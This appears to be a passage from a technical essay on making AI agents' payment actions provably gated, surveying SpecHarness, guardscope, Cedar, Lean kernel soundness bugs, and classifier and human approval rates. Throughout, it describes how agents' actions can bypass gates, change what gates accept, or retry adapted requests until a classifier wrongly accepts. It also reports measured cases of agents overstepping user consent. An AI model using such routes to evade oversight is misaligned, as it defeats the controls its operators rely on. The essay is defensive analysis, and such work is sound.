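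Checks were still missing seventeen years later. *PeX* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) examined all possible paths to each privileged function in version 4.18.5 of the kernel, looking for paths without the necessary check. It reported 36 new errors, and the kernel's developers confirmed 14 of them. According to the *PeX* slides, that version had 190 security-module hooks, and developers had placed many permission checks ad hoc.

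The slides illustrate the problem with two ways to change the name of a running process. Both end in the same kernel function, but only one passes a permission check on the way. A developer who reviewed only that one would conclude that the operation was protected.

An agent's environment is harder to analyse than Linux. The bank, the email provider and the company's own old scripts all belong in the graph, and no single team has the source code for all of them.

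### Different paths with the same effect

Two paths are effect-equivalent if they can cause the same protected effect, even if the requests look nothing alike. For example, a call to the transfer tool and a file in the invoice folder are effect-equivalent if both can lead to the debit of 900 euros.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, use this idea in SpecHarness, a system that turns an agent's written instructions into obligations and has a separate program enforce them. SpecHarness claims to prevent an action only if the action is "closed". In slightly simplified notation, the condition for an action a is

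Closed(a) ⇔ for every available path π: if π ~ a, then Governed(π, a) or Denied(π)

where π ~ a means that the path can produce an effect equivalent to that of a. Each such path must therefore be governed or denied. In the payment graph, denying a path means removing one of its arrows.

A path is governed only if the gate it passes through treats the request as action a and applies the rules for a. Suppose all the agent's internet traffic passes through a filter that scans uploads for viruses, and the agent uploads a payment file to the bank. The filter treats the file as an upload, finds no virus and lets it through, so the payment passes a gate without being compared with the officer's signature.

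The condition also depends on which effects count as equivalent. If the company protects "a debit of exactly 900 euros to this supplier", a path that can only pay 899 euros doesn't count as a path to the effect, and neither does one that pays 450 euros twice. It is safer to define the protected effect broadly, for example as any debit from the account, and have the gate check the amount and recipient.

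#### What the SpecHarness audit found

To find out which actions were closed, Li and colleagues drew a graph of the tools, program interfaces and storage that an agent could reach. They then ran 1,628 test cases against the parts of the system they hoped to include in the preventive claim, and found a bypass in 11 of them.

| Class of test | Cases | Bypasses found |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 220 | 0 |
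| Alternate path | 176 | 2 |
| Path handling | 264 | 3 |
| Subprocess (a program started by another program) | 132 | 4 |
| Malformed proposal | 220 | 0 |
| Scope of a permission token | 220 | 0 |
| Stale permission token | 220 | 0 |
| Fallback path | 176 | 2 |
| Total | 1,628 | 11 |

The system handled malformed requests and misused permission tokens without failure. Subprocesses had the highest failure rate, 4 in 132, or about 3%. A company that tested only whether its gate refuses bad requests would have missed all 11 bypasses.

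The team excluded paths and surfaces with bypasses from the preventive claim instead of relying on fixing every bypass, and reports that no unresolved bypass remained on the surfaces it kept. A surface is a group of actions that the agent can perform through one part of the system. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks for agents, 110 (44%) of the 250 obligations that SpecHarness could enforce strictly were on closed surfaces. The share of surfaces that were closed could be different, because one surface can support several obligations. The paper doesn't give the number of surfaces.

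For the other 140 obligations, SpecHarness lets the agent act in an isolated place and checks the result before accepting it. That is reasonable for a spreadsheet, which the agent can correct, but not for a bank transfer, because the supplier would already have the money by the time of the check.

Even the 44% holds only under stated conditions: the graph must contain every relevant path, the definition of equivalence must be right, and the trusted components must work and be uncompromised. The guarantee excludes undeclared external channels and effects outside the environment SpecHarness can observe. If nobody had put the nightly batch in the graph, it would be an undeclared channel, and none of the 1,628 tests would have covered it.

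### Where the gate stands

SpecHarness starts from an action and looks for all paths to it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) starts from a gate and examines which paths it covers, given its placement. The paper considers eight placements used in practice. It first works out which types of path each placement should cover, then compares the records of real products with what the operating system's kernel observed.

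Their list has 15 types of path, grouped into nine families. In the list, "harness" means the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. A tool server is a separate program that offers tools to the harness.

| Family | Path types | Missed by every placement outside the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Work inside the harness's own process | 2 | 1 |
| Programs that the harness starts | 2 | 1 |
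| Network connections other than tool calls | 2 | 1 |
| Tool calls over the web | 1 | 0 |
| Tool calls to a server on the same computer | 2 | 0 |
| Tool calls made from inside another tool | 1 | 0 |
| Delegation to another agent | 1 | 0 |
| Tasks handed to a scheduler or similar service | 1 | 1 |
| Channels that involve no ordinary tool call | 3 | 1 |

The last column counts five paths in total: file and network operations that the harness performs directly, connections through a helper program on the same computer, tasks handed to a scheduler, programs that keep running in the background, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. In the first case, the harness approves a tool but doesn't check the individual operations that the tool's code then performs.

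The next table shows the number of paths with each outcome for each placement. A path is "checked" if it crosses the gate and "blocked" if something else, such as a network filter, makes it unusable. Some outcomes depend on how the company has set up its system.

| Placement of the control | Checked | Blocked | Depends on set-up | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway for tool calls over the web | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
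| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network connections blocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| The harness's permission system and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A control in the kernel covers the most paths, because a program needs the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. In principle, it misses only work that stays entirely in the harness's memory, though whether it catches the scheduler path depends on what it monitors. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified use one of the other placements.

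The kernel also has a serious disadvantage as the place for a payment gate. A control there can detect that a program opens a file or contacts a certain address, but it can't identify which tool call caused this or what the message contains. It could block every connection to the bank, but it couldn't check whether a payment matches the officer's signature.

#### What happened when the controls ran

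For the measurements, the researchers replayed a fixed list of 15 actions without a model, so that every run had the same actions. A separate sensor recorded events in the kernel. If the sensor recorded an action taking effect and the control had no record of a decision about it, the action counted as a bypass. Before each run, the control had to refuse a forbidden action, because a control that hadn't finished starting up would otherwise appear to have poor coverage.

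Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started programs, used the network directly or accessed credentials. Two of the runs almost mirrored each other:

- With the harness's permission system and a gateway, the controls checked all seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions.
- ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked seven of the other eight actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed all seven tool calls and one network message, so it missed eight of 15 actions in total.

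ActPlane's result is far below the 13 out of 15 path types that a control in the kernel could cover in theory. Such a control checks an operation only if there is a hook for that operation, as with the permission checks in Linux, and ActPlane had no suitable hook for the actions it missed. It also failed to load on two other kernel versions the researchers tried.

The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 path types: tool calls over the web, one type of local tool call, direct operations by the harness, and direct network connections. The results for these four matched the predictions at the other placements. For the remaining 11 path types, and for every outcome that depends on the set-up, the table rests on the researchers' analysis alone. The list of path types came from discussions between the researchers and two AI models, which is a sensible way to find candidates but doesn't prove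 that the list is complete.

#### Whether combining controls helps

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls outside the kernel lets a company inspect more details of each action but adds no coverage. They argue that five path types escape all of these controls, so they also escape any combination. This is correct for those five, but it doesn't show that a combination adds no coverage, and their table contradicts that conclusion.

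The harness's permission system misses nine path types, including direct network connections. Adding a gateway and blocking direct connections closes that path and may close three others, depending on the set-up. The remaining five still bypass both controls.

The claim holds only if "coverage" means paths that a control checks, because no gateway is certain to check a path that the harness doesn't already check. For a prevention guarantee, a blocked path is as good as a checked one, so the closure condition accepts either. The table also oddly lists two path types as missed when the harness and gateway are combined, but as dependent on the set-up when the gateway is used alone. Adding a second control shouldn't make the first one cover less.

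The measurements suggest that combining controls can help a lot. If the harness's permission system, the gateway and ActPlane had each performed as well together as they did separately, they would have missed only one of the 15 actions, a network message. That message didn't get out in the runs with direct connections blocked. But nobody ran all these controls at once, and a result for four types of path can't establish a guarantee for every type.

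### Taking away the agent's power to pay

A list of paths can fail by missing a single obscure one. The company can avoid having to think of every path in advance by taking away something the agent would need on any of them. The three main ways to do this each cut the payment graph in a different place.

| Measure | Where it cuts the graph | What can remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | at the agent: its only arrow leads to the gate | programs and people beyond the gate that act on what the agent sends |
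| Credentials held only by the gate | at the bank's entrance: nobody else can log in | other ways into the same account |
| Check at the resource | at the effect: the bank itself acts as the gate | kinds of debit that the bank doesn't check |

#### Isolation

The company can run the agent on a separate computer whose only connection leads to the gate, so that it has to analyse one connection instead of everything the agent might try on an open network. The gateways in the guardscope study that block direct connections are a partial version of this, and apply the principle of fail-safe defaults to network connections.

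Complete isolation would make the agent useless, because it has to read invoices and deliver results. The company has to trace everything that each exception to the isolation makes possible. If the agent can save files in the invoice folder, the nightly batch will still pay any invoices it puts there.

#### Credentials held only by the gate

The gate holds the only credential for the bank connection and uses it after checking the officer's signature. The agent may be able to reach the bank's computers, but it can't log in. Even if the agent follows instructions in a forged invoice, it can't reveal the credential, because it never has access to it.

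This works only if there is no other credential. A bank account often has several, such as a portal login, a company card, and a standing permission for a supplier to collect money. Backups and old configuration files may also contain copies. Searching for credentials is still easier than searching for paths, because the bank can list the credentials it accepts and the company can cancel those it doesn't need.

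The gate must also decide independently whether to use the credential. Wu and colleagues show this with a hardware security module, a device that stores a signing key and never reveals it. In one version, the client controls all the credentials and approvals the module requires, so it can get a signature on anything even though the key stays safe inside the device. In the other version, the module also requires a condition that its own operator controls, so the client can no longer get a signature by itself. A payment gate that pays whenever the agent's program reports "approved" resembles the first version.

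#### A check at the resource

If the bank itself refuses every debit that lacks the officer's signature, it no longer matters whether a request came from the transfer tool, the nightly batch or the web portal, because they all end at the same check. The company can even leave a path out of its graph without harm, as long as the path ends at that check.

Wu and colleagues compare two versions of a transfer requested by an AI agent. Both have the same components and sequence of steps, so a diagram of the components would look the same. In the first, one party controls the agent, the policy service, the final check and the connection to the ledger, including all updates, so a break-in at that party is enough to move the money. In the second, another party controls the final check and the ledger. The agent's side can prepare and request a transfer but can't complete it, and the ledger's side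 can't complete one without a request from the agent's side.

This measure works only if the bank applies the rule to every kind of debit. If the bank requires a second signature for transfers but not for card payments, the card remains an open path. Where a bank offers a rule that covers the whole account, it protects the 900 euros better than the other two measures, because it depends least on what the agent can reach. The company should still isolate the agent from the officer's signing device, since the bank would accept a signature made with it.

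### Paths that change the gate

So far, the gate has stayed the same while the agent looked for a way around it. But somebody can install new software on the gate, replace its keys, restore it from a backup or switch it off for maintenance. Wu and colleagues treat each of these as a possible first part of a path:

original system → changed system → effect

A gate passes their test only if it also covers the paths that begin with such a change.

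One example is a device that signs messages. One party sends the commands, a second runs the gate and the part that makes the signatures, and a third can install maintenance software and sign in maintenance mode. In ordinary use, a signature needs the first two parties together. But the third party can install its software and then sign alone, without passing the gate. Someone who studied only the ordinary process would wrongly conclude that no single party could produce a signature.

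There are four ways to defeat a gate, and only one of them is a path around it. In the payment example, they might look like this:

| What someone does to the gate | Example | Does the payment still pass the gate? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its rule | An administrator raises the limit for unsigned payments from 500 to 5,000 euros. | yes |
| Supplies everything it asks for | The agent's program fills in the "approved" field that the gate reads. | yes |
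| Disables its refusal | An emergency setting makes the gate accept every request. | possibly |
| Avoids it | The nightly batch pays from the invoice folder. | no |

The graph test finds only the last of these, unless the company adds arrows that lead into the gate. The guarantee can be false even if every payment passes the gate.

The company should therefore treat a change to the gate as a protected effect with its own gate. For example, an agent that maintains the company's software may be able to edit the program that checks the accounts-payable agent. An edit to that program should need approval from someone neither agent can impersonate. The procedure for replacing lost keys needs the same protection. If the help desk issues the officer a new signing device after a phone call, anyone who can imitate her on the phone can get one and use it to authorise the debit.

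The company can't protect every gate with another gate, so at some point it has to trust somebody to make changes that no gate checks. It can still choose who that is, and require two people who don't report to each other.

### Which parties can cause the payment together

Once the company has a list of paths, including those that change the gate, it can ask which parties would have to cooperate to use each one. Wu and colleagues call a set of components a trust domain if one party controls them all or one break-in would compromise them all. For a path w, let Req(w) be the set of trust domains that w needs. A group of domains can cause the effect if it includes every domain in Req(w) for at least one path w.

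The most informative groups are the minimal sufficient coalitions, which can cause the effect but couldn't if any member dropped out. To find them, one lists Req(w) for every path and deletes each set that contains a smaller one from the list. The signing device has two paths:

- ordinary use: {command sender, gate operator}
- maintenance: {maintainer}

Neither set contains the other, so both are minimal. If a minimal coalition has only one member, that party can cause the effect alone.

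Counting people instead of domains can be misleading. Suppose a payment needs signatures from two of three finance officers, but the same help desk can reset all three accounts. Whoever controls the help desk can sign as two of the officers, so the rule gives only as much protection as a single domain. Wu and colleagues make a similar comparison, in which satisfying the same two-out-of-three rule requires control of several domains or just one, depending on who controls credential recovery.

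#### Five domains or three

Their longest example is the product of their own employer, Havenlon. They analysed design documents and program code and did not carry out a security audit. The protected action is a signature with a key stored in the device. In the ordinary process, it needs five domains:

1. a Linux computer that sends the command
2. the controller of the user's signature
3. the controller of an online service's signature
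4. the Arbiter, a component that verifies both signatures and acts as the gate
5. the component that holds the key and signs

The Arbiter checks the two signatures against public keys in stored certificates. In the model, the Linux computer can replace these certificates, and the analysis found no separate approval for doing so. The Arbiter then accepts signatures made with keys that the Linux side controls. The coalition no longer needs the user or the online service, only the Linux computer, the Arbiter and the signing component. These three all belong to the original five, so the set of five isn't minimal.

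The request still passes the Arbiter, so this isn't a bypass and the graph test wouldn't find it. It belongs in the first two rows of the table of ways to defeat a gate, because the Linux side changes what the gate accepts and then supplies all of it.

Counting three separate domains may also overstate the protection. The Arbiter counts as one because it has to process the request, but it does so mechanically, so an intruder on the Linux computer can get the Arbiter's acceptance without breaking into it. According to the analysis, the Linux side still can't complete the signature alone, because the Arbiter and the signing component must both contribute.

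The separation of the domains is an assumption. Wu and colleagues found that the Arbiter and the signing component have different functions, but not that different parties control their updates and recovery. If one party could update both, the coalition of three would shrink to two. The paper leaves open whether one party can do so in the deployed product. To learn how many parties an intruder would have to compromise to get a signature, a customer would have to ask Havenlon who can install software on each component and who can replace the certificates.

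## Whether the checker accepts only what it should

Even if every path to the debit passes through the gate, the checker inside the gate can decide wrongly. It might release a payment that nobody validly authorised, or hold back one that the finance officer properly signed. The guarantee rules out only the first mistake.

### Soundness and completeness

Let C(x) mean that payment x has a valid authorisation, and Accept(x) that the checker lets x through. A checker may have two properties:

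- *Soundness*: for every x, if Accept(x), then C(x).
- *Completeness*: for every x, if C(x), then Accept(x).

Prevention needs only soundness. If the bank pays only what the checker accepts, and everything the checker accepts has a valid authorisation, then every payment has one. An unsound checker can let the bank pay a thief. The checker doesn't have to be complete for prevention to hold, although an incomplete one leaves some suppliers waiting for their money.

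The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark for programs that check mathematical proofs, has the same priorities. It ranks checkers by how many invalid proofs they accept, and considers wrongly refused valid proofs only to break ties. In November 2026 it ran 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones, and nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. A crash or a time-out counts as declining to answer, which has little effect on a checker's rank. A checker written in the typesetting language TeX gave no answer on 50 of the valid proofs and still ranked above one that wrongly refused seven.

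### What refusals cost

A gate fails closed if it refuses whenever its checker can't reach a decision, for instance because the list of authorised officers is offline. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a setting that works like this. According to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), a user can switch off any of five categories of approval prompt, and Codex then refuses requests in that category.

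Failing closed protects soundness but blocks some legitimate work. If a checker wrongly refuses 1% of 50,000 legitimate invoices a year, someone has to sort out 500 of them, or about two every working day.

When a checker refuses too much, people often loosen the gate, which can then end up protecting very little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command that begins with the word "python", which covers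 any program written in that language.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a feature that has a second AI agent review Codex's requests, instead recommends that users redraw the boundary if too many routine actions need review. Safe work should stay inside the boundary, and the reviewer should remain as strict as before. In the payment example, the agent could read invoices and draft payments freely, and only the payment itself would have to pass the gate.

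### Fixed rules and the example of Cedar

Cedar is a language for authorisation rules from Amazon Web Services. Its engine allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. A company could write its payment rule like this:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"payables", action == Action::"Pay", resource)
when { context.signed == true };
```

Another part of the gate has to verify the officer's signature and fill in the field "signed", because Cedar only reads the result.

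Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe what the team proved. They wrote a model of Cedar, about 1,700 lines long, in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They then proved seven properties of the model:

1. If any forbid rule applies, Cedar denies the request.
2. If no permit rule applies, Cedar denies the request.
3. If Cedar allows a request, some permit rule applied.
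4. The order of the rules and any duplicates make no difference.
5. Cedar can skip rules that are irrelevant to a request without changing the decision.
6. A rule that passes Cedar's validator, which examines rules in advance, never causes a type error, such as an attempt to compare two people by size.
7. Cedar's functions always finish.

These proofs cover every possible request, but they apply to the model, and customers run a separate program of about 15,700 lines of Rust code. To check whether the two agree, the team generates millions of random rules and requests, sends them to both and compares the answers. It runs each of these tests for six hours a day.

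While working on the proofs, the team found four bugs in the validator, including one that could make it run forever. Random testing had missed that bug because the inputs that trigger it are extremely rare. Testing found 21 other faults: ten disagreements between the program and the model, eight bugs in the code that reads and formats rules, and three cases in which the validator approved rules that then caused type errors. The model was wrong in one of the disagreements, because it rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. Comparing the program with the model would not have revealed a mistake they shared.

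The tests also missed some bugs in the Rust program. One affected the operation "in", which decides whether somebody belongs to a group. A rule such as "the signer must be in the group of finance officers" would depend on that operation. The program also accepted some malformed rules, which the tests missed because the random generator produced only well-formed ones and the team had no model of the part that reads rules.

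Errors while a rule is running need particular care. If a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule and decides by the others. This is safe for the permit rule above, since without it Cedar denies the payment. But suppose the company had expressed its policy the other way round:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"payables", action == Action::"Pay", resource);
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Pay", resource)
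when { context.signed == false };
```

If a request lacks the field "signed", the forbid rule causes an error, the checker ignores the rule, and the general permit allows the payment. The validator protects against this only for requests that have the form the company declared. The first version is better because it denies the payment even when a request does not have that form.

None of the seven properties shows that the company wrote the right rule. Cedar can help a little by translating two sets of rules into logic and using a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to look for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If no such request exists, an edit from one set to the other hasn't changed which requests are allowed. This answer can be wrong if the solver has a bug. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a bug in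 cvc5, a widely used solver, that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

### Proof checkers

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. A formal proof spells out its steps, so the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, only has to confirm that each step follows the rules. The program that found the proof can be huge, unreliable or hostile, because a sound kernel rejects any proof with a wrong step. A gate could therefore require the agent to supply a proof that its action satisfies the company's rule.

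In the summer of 2026, several people showed that Lean's kernel was not sound. On 22 July, Lean's release notes (2026) announced a fix for a fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the fault to get any statement accepted as a theorem, even a false one.

A more serious case followed within days. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post that quotes an account of the incident, reports that on 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of an obviously false statement and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix within an hour. Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list three more soundness faults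 and a possible fourth, all fixed by 10 August.

Kumar's false proof also passed Nanoda, a separately written checker. Nanoda didn't have the same fault, but according to Lean's notes of 28 July 2026 it had an unrelated one, and a single proof could exploit both. A second checker still helps, because an attacker needs a fault in each, but it helps less if one checker derives from the other. The Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean probably shares some bugs with the official kernel, because its author based it on the kernel's code. *Lean4Lean* describes Carneiro's ongoing work to prove lean4lean correct, which has already uncovered one soundness bug.

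Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not only in Lean. Such bugs rarely trouble mathematicians, who have no reason to write proofs that exploit them. A payment gate is more exposed because the agent chooses which proof to submit, and an agent that keeps trying until a proof is accepted may find an invalid one that the checker accepts because of a bug.

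### Faults at the edges of verified software

Even with a sound kernel, we would still have to trust other components. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem. This time the error was in a basic function that extracts pieces of text, not in the kernel. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

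Earlier studies had found similar weaknesses around verified code. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems (programs that run across several computers) that their developers had proved correct. They found 16 bugs, mostly where the verified code relied on assumptions about the unverified code around it.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a similar result from a test in April 2026. AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compression program, together with a proof that decompression exactly reverses compression. Another AI agent attacked the code over a weekend with more than 105 million automated test runs, with the proofs removed so that they wouldn't discourage it. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends, and it crashed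 the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. The post also cites a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified compiler, which found bugs in the unverified front end and none in the verified optimisation stages.

Verification worked well in these cases, but only where someone had applied it. For the payment gate, the equivalent edges are the code that reads the request, the code that looks up the officer's key and the connection to the bank. A proof about the gate's decision doesn't cover them.

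### AI classifiers

Some conditions are too vague for a fixed rule to check. A rule can check "the officer signed this payment" but not "the user would want this", so developers of coding agents use a second AI model to judge the latter. Nobody has a proof that covers every request such a model might receive, so developers can only offer error rates on samples.

In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier decides whether the agent's riskier actions may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards refusal. The second reviews the refused actions more slowly and may allow them.

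| Test set | Kind of error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | harmless action refused | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped | dangerous action accepted | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | dangerous action accepted | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only turn refusals into acceptances, so it makes the classifier more complete but less sound. Anthropic accepted the loss of soundness because the first stage alone would have interrupted too much legitimate work.

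The 17% figure is about nine of 52 actions, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user who tells an agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. In the payment example, this would be like treating the officer's signature on one invoice as approval for another. A fixed rule that compares the exact payment with the approval avoids this mistake.

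*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on tasks whose instructions were deliberately ambiguous about how much the agent was allowed to do. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the results. The agent took 253 actions across 128 scenarios. An AI judge, with some human verification, labelled 142 of these as actions the system should have blocked, but 115 of the 142 (81%) went ahead.

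The classifier was responsible for only some of these misses. Of the 253 actions, 160 reached it, and the reported rates imply that it accepted 64 of the 91 bad ones among them, or 70%. The other 51 bad actions never reached it, mainly because Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without asking. A better classifier wouldn't have stopped those, because the failure was in path coverage.

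OpenAI's reviewer for Codex refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of those in which hidden instructions had taken control of the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that out of a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the agent's sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security, because testers had misled it into approving commands.

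Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own test cases, so these figures don't show which company has the better checker. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it changes only the approval step for most of its approvers.

### Human approvers

Human approvers can perform much worse than a classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

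Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands the tester had approved, and testers blocked six the classifier had allowed. The rest of the table follows from these numbers.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A system that required both approvals would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed. They caught six, presumably because some commands look harmless to both people and AI models. Multiplying the two error rates would therefore overstate the protection from a second approver.

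The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are harmless, so the 97% isn't an error rate, but the same users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. They seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

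These results call for caution because Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and the testers had no money or code of their own at stake. A finance officer may well be more careful with her company's account, but she would have about 200 payments to sign every working day and may not read the last one as closely as the first. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

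Where a fixed rule can express the condition, the company should use one, and any added AI or human check should only be able to refuse actions the rule allows. A check that can overrule the rule can make the gate less sound, but one that can only refuse can't, however bad its judgement.

### Genuine approval on false information

Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice for goods that the company never received. The agent prepares the payment, and the officer reads the invoice, believes it and signs. Her signature is genuine and covers exactly this payee and amount. The checker accepts the payment, as it should, and the fraudster receives 900 euros.

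This is a misinformed approval. It doesn't violate the prevention guarantee, because the payment had a valid authorisation. Making the checker stricter about signatures would change nothing, because the mistake happened before the request reached the gate.

AI checkers have the same problem, and giving them more information doesn't necessarily solve it. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. But when Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse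 on cases where the agent had overstepped. The classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the agent's actions, but it also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Delegation can mislead a checker too. When one agent passes a task to a helper agent, the helper's checker receives the first agent's instruction in place of the user's, so everything the helper does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while the user's words are still available for comparison.

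The finance officer has an advantage over the classifier because she can consult other sources. Her approval screen should show the supplier's account number and the delivery record from systems the agent can't edit. If it shows only the agent's summary, she can judge little more than whether the summary is persuasive.

### From error rates to the chance of a failure

A small error rate can still make a failure likely if there are many attempts. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 0.1% of bad requests and receives 1,000 of them in a year. If each decision is independent of the others, the probability that it refuses them all is

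0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. To bring this below 1%, the company would need an error rate of about 0.001%, a hundred times lower.

A gate can also limit the number of attempts. Claude Code prompts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. If a checker wrongly accepts 0.1% of bad requests, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 independent bad requests is about 2%. If it wrongly accepts 17%, the chance is about 98%, so a limit of 20 does little to help.

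Real attempts are rarely independent. If an agent repeats the same request to a checker with fixed rules, it gets the same answer, so 1,000 repetitions are no more dangerous than one. An agent that adapts its requests is a greater threat than the calculation suggests. Claude Code and Codex both tell the agent why they refused an action, so that it can find a safer way to do its job. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its refusals. But an agent that keeps pursuing the forbidden action can use the same explanations to get closer to a request that the checker wrongly accepts.

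For such an agent, the error rate on a fixed set of test cases is a poor guide. Lean's kernel is an extreme example. Its false acceptance rate on honest proofs would have looked like zero, but anyone who knew about the fault could get a false theorem accepted every time.

The checker is also only one of the places where the guarantee can fail. An unauthorised debit requires at least one of three events: a bypass of the gate, a false acceptance by the checker, or a forgery, in which someone produces the officer's signature without her, for example with a stolen key. Over any given period, therefore,

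P(unauthorised debit) ≤ P(bypass) + P(false acceptance) + P(forgery)

This inequality, the union bound, holds even if the events influence each other. Adding the probabilities counts any overlap more than once, so the sum can be too high but never too low.

Suppose the company estimates the chances for the coming year at 2% for a bypass, 0.5% for a false acceptance and 0.1% for a forgery. The total risk is then at most 2.6%. A perfect checker would lower this bound only to 2.1%, while halving the chance of a bypass would lower it to 1.6%. The company should therefore look for forgotten passwords and old payment scripts before it pays for a better checker.

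If the checker wrongly accepts each of n bad requests with probability p, the chance of at least one false acceptance is at most n × p, whether or not the errors are independent. When p is 0.1%, this bound is 1% for ten requests and 100% for 1,000, at which point it is no longer informative. The value of p must also be the error rate for the requests this agent will make. A test on other requests can't establish that rate if the agent adapts.

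The company will have to guess some of these numbers. It can measure a checker's errors on a sample, but it has no comparable way to measure the chance that its list of paths is missing one. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing the three risks than for setting a figure in a contract. It also leaves out the 900 euros the officer approved because of a forged invoice, since that payment was authorised.

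## What must hold in the world for an approved action to be safe

The payment for the forged invoice passed every check because the officer had signed it. Its safety depended on whether the supplier had delivered the goods, which the gate never examined. A gate checks records such as signatures, balances and delivery notes, so its decisions protect the company only if those records are true and the rules about them are right.

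*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) turns these dependencies into the assumptions of a theorem. In its framework, PC2, an AI agent works under a formal contract, and before each tool call it must prove mathematically that the call can't break the contract. If the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers every agent, including a malicious one.

### A proof before every call

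The paper's main example is a travel contract. A family hires a travel agency, whose AI agent has to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Three clauses must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from an AI model that judges photos and reviews. The family and the agency fix the model and its prompt when they sign.

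The agent runs inside the Airlock, a program that holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. The agent can reach the outside world only through the tools that the Airlock offers. A tool call has four steps:

1. The agent chooses a call, such as booking Hotel Aurora for 900 euros, and writes a proof for it in Lean.
2. The Airlock works out from the contract which statement the proof has to establish.
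3. A proof checker tests whether the proof establishes that statement.
4. If it does, the Airlock carries out the call and returns the result. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message.

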